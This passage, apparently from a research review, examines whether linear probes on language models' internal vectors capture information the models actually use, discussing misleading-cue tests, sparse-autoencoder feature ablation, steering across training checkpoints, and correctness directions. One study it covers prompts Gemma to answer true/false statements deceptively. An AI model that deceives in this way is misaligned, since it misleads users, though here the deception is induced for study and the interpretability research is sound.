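Valid and invalid arguments share the same contents and templates, so neither content nor template reveals whether an argument is valid. There are also 2,680 items in each of the four combinations of valid or invalid argument and affirmative or negative statement about B. A probe that only detected negation in that statement would therefore be at chance on validity.

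When researchers cannot build such a dataset, they can at least test the probe on examples with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On the ordinary test set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted every part correctly for 94.0% of requests, but classifiers that used only the text reached 83% to 86%. On 220 requests with misleading cues, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the text classifiers' accuracy fell to between 36% and 39%.

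The probe's lead is 8 to 11 points on the ordinary test set and more than 20 on the misleading requests, which is better evidence that the vectors hold something beyond surface wording. The misleading requests also show that much of the original 94% depended on cues that happened to be reliable. A similar set for SICK would include neutral pairs with high word overlap and contradictions without negation.

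### A truth probe and the features behind it

Even a probe that passes these tests may find information that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by probing Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for whether a statement is true. The twelve datasets covered topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and six were negated versions of the other six. The prompt instructed the model to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

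To see what the probe relies on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. Its dictionary has 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in the feature. The rankings had little in common. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both, though this is more than the average of less than one expected by chance.

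They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the vector and counted how often the answer changed. "Shared" features rank highly in both lists. The next table also gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by alignment and by how strongly they are active | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 0.05 |
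| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe affect its score more than the shared features do, but change only half as many of the model's answers. A large probe weight is therefore a poor guide to what drives those answers. Accounting for whether a feature is active at all is a simple improvement, as the first row shows.

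The title suggests a stronger result than the paper reports. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction instead of individual features, 18.1% of the answers changed, so the model is sensitive to the direction that the probe found. The study mainly shows that the probe's weights do not reveal which components of that direction matter. The contrast between shared features and those that only the probe ranked highly was also smaller when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of probe-only features.

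The model initially answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and was right about 40% of the time. Its answers depended only loosely on truth, even though the probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features play a causal role, but the model had initially answered "False" only 90 times, so the removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

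### Readable early in training, but hard to steer

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines the same question over the course of training, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Four families of tasks contrast answers while varying distractions, prior biases and related wrong patterns. At each checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target variable, how well the model's own answer scores reflected it, and whether adding the probe's direction to the vector improved those scores.

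The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The answer scores developed much later; in the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions of the same length. It made the answers significantly worse in four cases, all within the first 2,000 steps, and significantly better in one. About two of 48 comparisons would be significant by chance at this significance threshold, so only the cluster of early negative effects is notable.

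Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. An AUROC of 0.99 at step 1,000, when the largest model's answers were still near chance, may mean that the variable is easy to recover from the wording of the prompt. The tasks contrast answer formats by design. The earliest checkpoint already had some training, so a probe on the same network at step 0 is needed to show how much training contributed. If that probe also reached 0.99, early readability would be another case of incidental encoding.

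One problem with the steering results is that the standard edit always had length 1, while in the 12-billion-parameter model the typical size of the vector's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The edit was therefore about 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other strengths and reports flat results in the cases without an effect, so it is less likely that the edits were too weak. In the two largest models, however, typical random edits changed the answer score by 0.029 and 0.033, so an effect of 0.016, the largest that the probe's direction had in any model, would be undetectable there.

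Xun planned the analysis in advance. The results were indeterminate for both main hypotheses, which concerned when control emerges with scale and with training. Repeating the analysis on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction, which counts as weak support under Xun's rules.

A model may still use a variable even if steering along the probe's direction fails. Ramos Fernandez notes earlier evidence that directions based on differences between averages affect behaviour more than those found by logistic regression, the method Xun used. Doan and colleagues' directions for polarity changed answers in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but their search had selected the directions for that effect.

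### Do the vectors hold more than the output?

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that, for analogies in stories, probes recover information that prompting does not always bring out. The Leiden thesis reports the same kind of gap. The size of such gaps depends heavily on how researchers measure the output.

Some of the largest reported gaps come from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between the vectors for correct and wrong answers across fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their vectors extend along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 48% to 80% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 46% to 59%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%.

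The baseline explains at least part of these gains. It scores each answer separately by the average log-probability of its words, so the model never compares the options, and an answer can lose because of unusual phrasing. When Sahoo and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B all the options and asked for a letter, it answered 93.6% of ARC questions correctly. Qwen3-14B is a larger and newer model, but the low baselines may still be due more to the scoring method than to unused knowledge.

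The direction also generalises poorly. Directions from ARC, TruthfulQA and a biology test were nearly at right angles to each other in most models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible next sentence, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among a model's own free-form answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, while choosing perfectly would have given 46.7%. They suggest that models represent several kinds of correctness and attribute the trivia result to a mismatch in format. The directions may also capture how each benchmark words its right and wrong answers. A text-only classifier trained on the same fifty questions would help separate these explanations.

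Two studies with stronger output baselines found much less additional information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) predicted errors from a combination of output measures, then added the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already close to perfect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models.

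The vectors seem to hold some information that the output measures miss, since the gains in the first study were statistically reliable and Carmichael could not recover the remaining signal from the output. But comparing a trained probe with an untrained reading of the output usually exaggerates the difference.

### Which lessons carry over from NLI encoders

Probes on large language models need baselines just as probes on NLI classifiers do. A probe on the last prompt token can exploit dataset format as easily as earlier probes could exploit the templates in HANS. When a probe disagrees with the model's answer, the disagreement is as ambiguous as it was when the answer came from a classification head.

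Other methods need changes before they can be used on these models. If researchers use *LEACE* to delete monotonicity from the last token's vector halfway through a language model, later layers can copy it back from other tokens. Deleting it at the final layer prevents this, because only normalisation and one matrix remain, but the deletion may then come too late, as it may have on NLI-XY.

Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets are harder to reproduce for large language models, because researchers cannot easily remove tense or negation from the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a control dataset would test only what the fine-tuning adds. For the same reason, researchers largely do not know how much of a prompted model's NLI information comes from NLI examples in its training data and how much from general text.

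The studies above also test models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models, and most probe a single vector from before the answer begins. Many current models write out long reasoning first, a feature Sahoo and colleagues deliberately turned off. When a model works out the label while it writes, the last prompt token may not yet encode the label, so a failed probe there would be weak evidence of what the model can infer.
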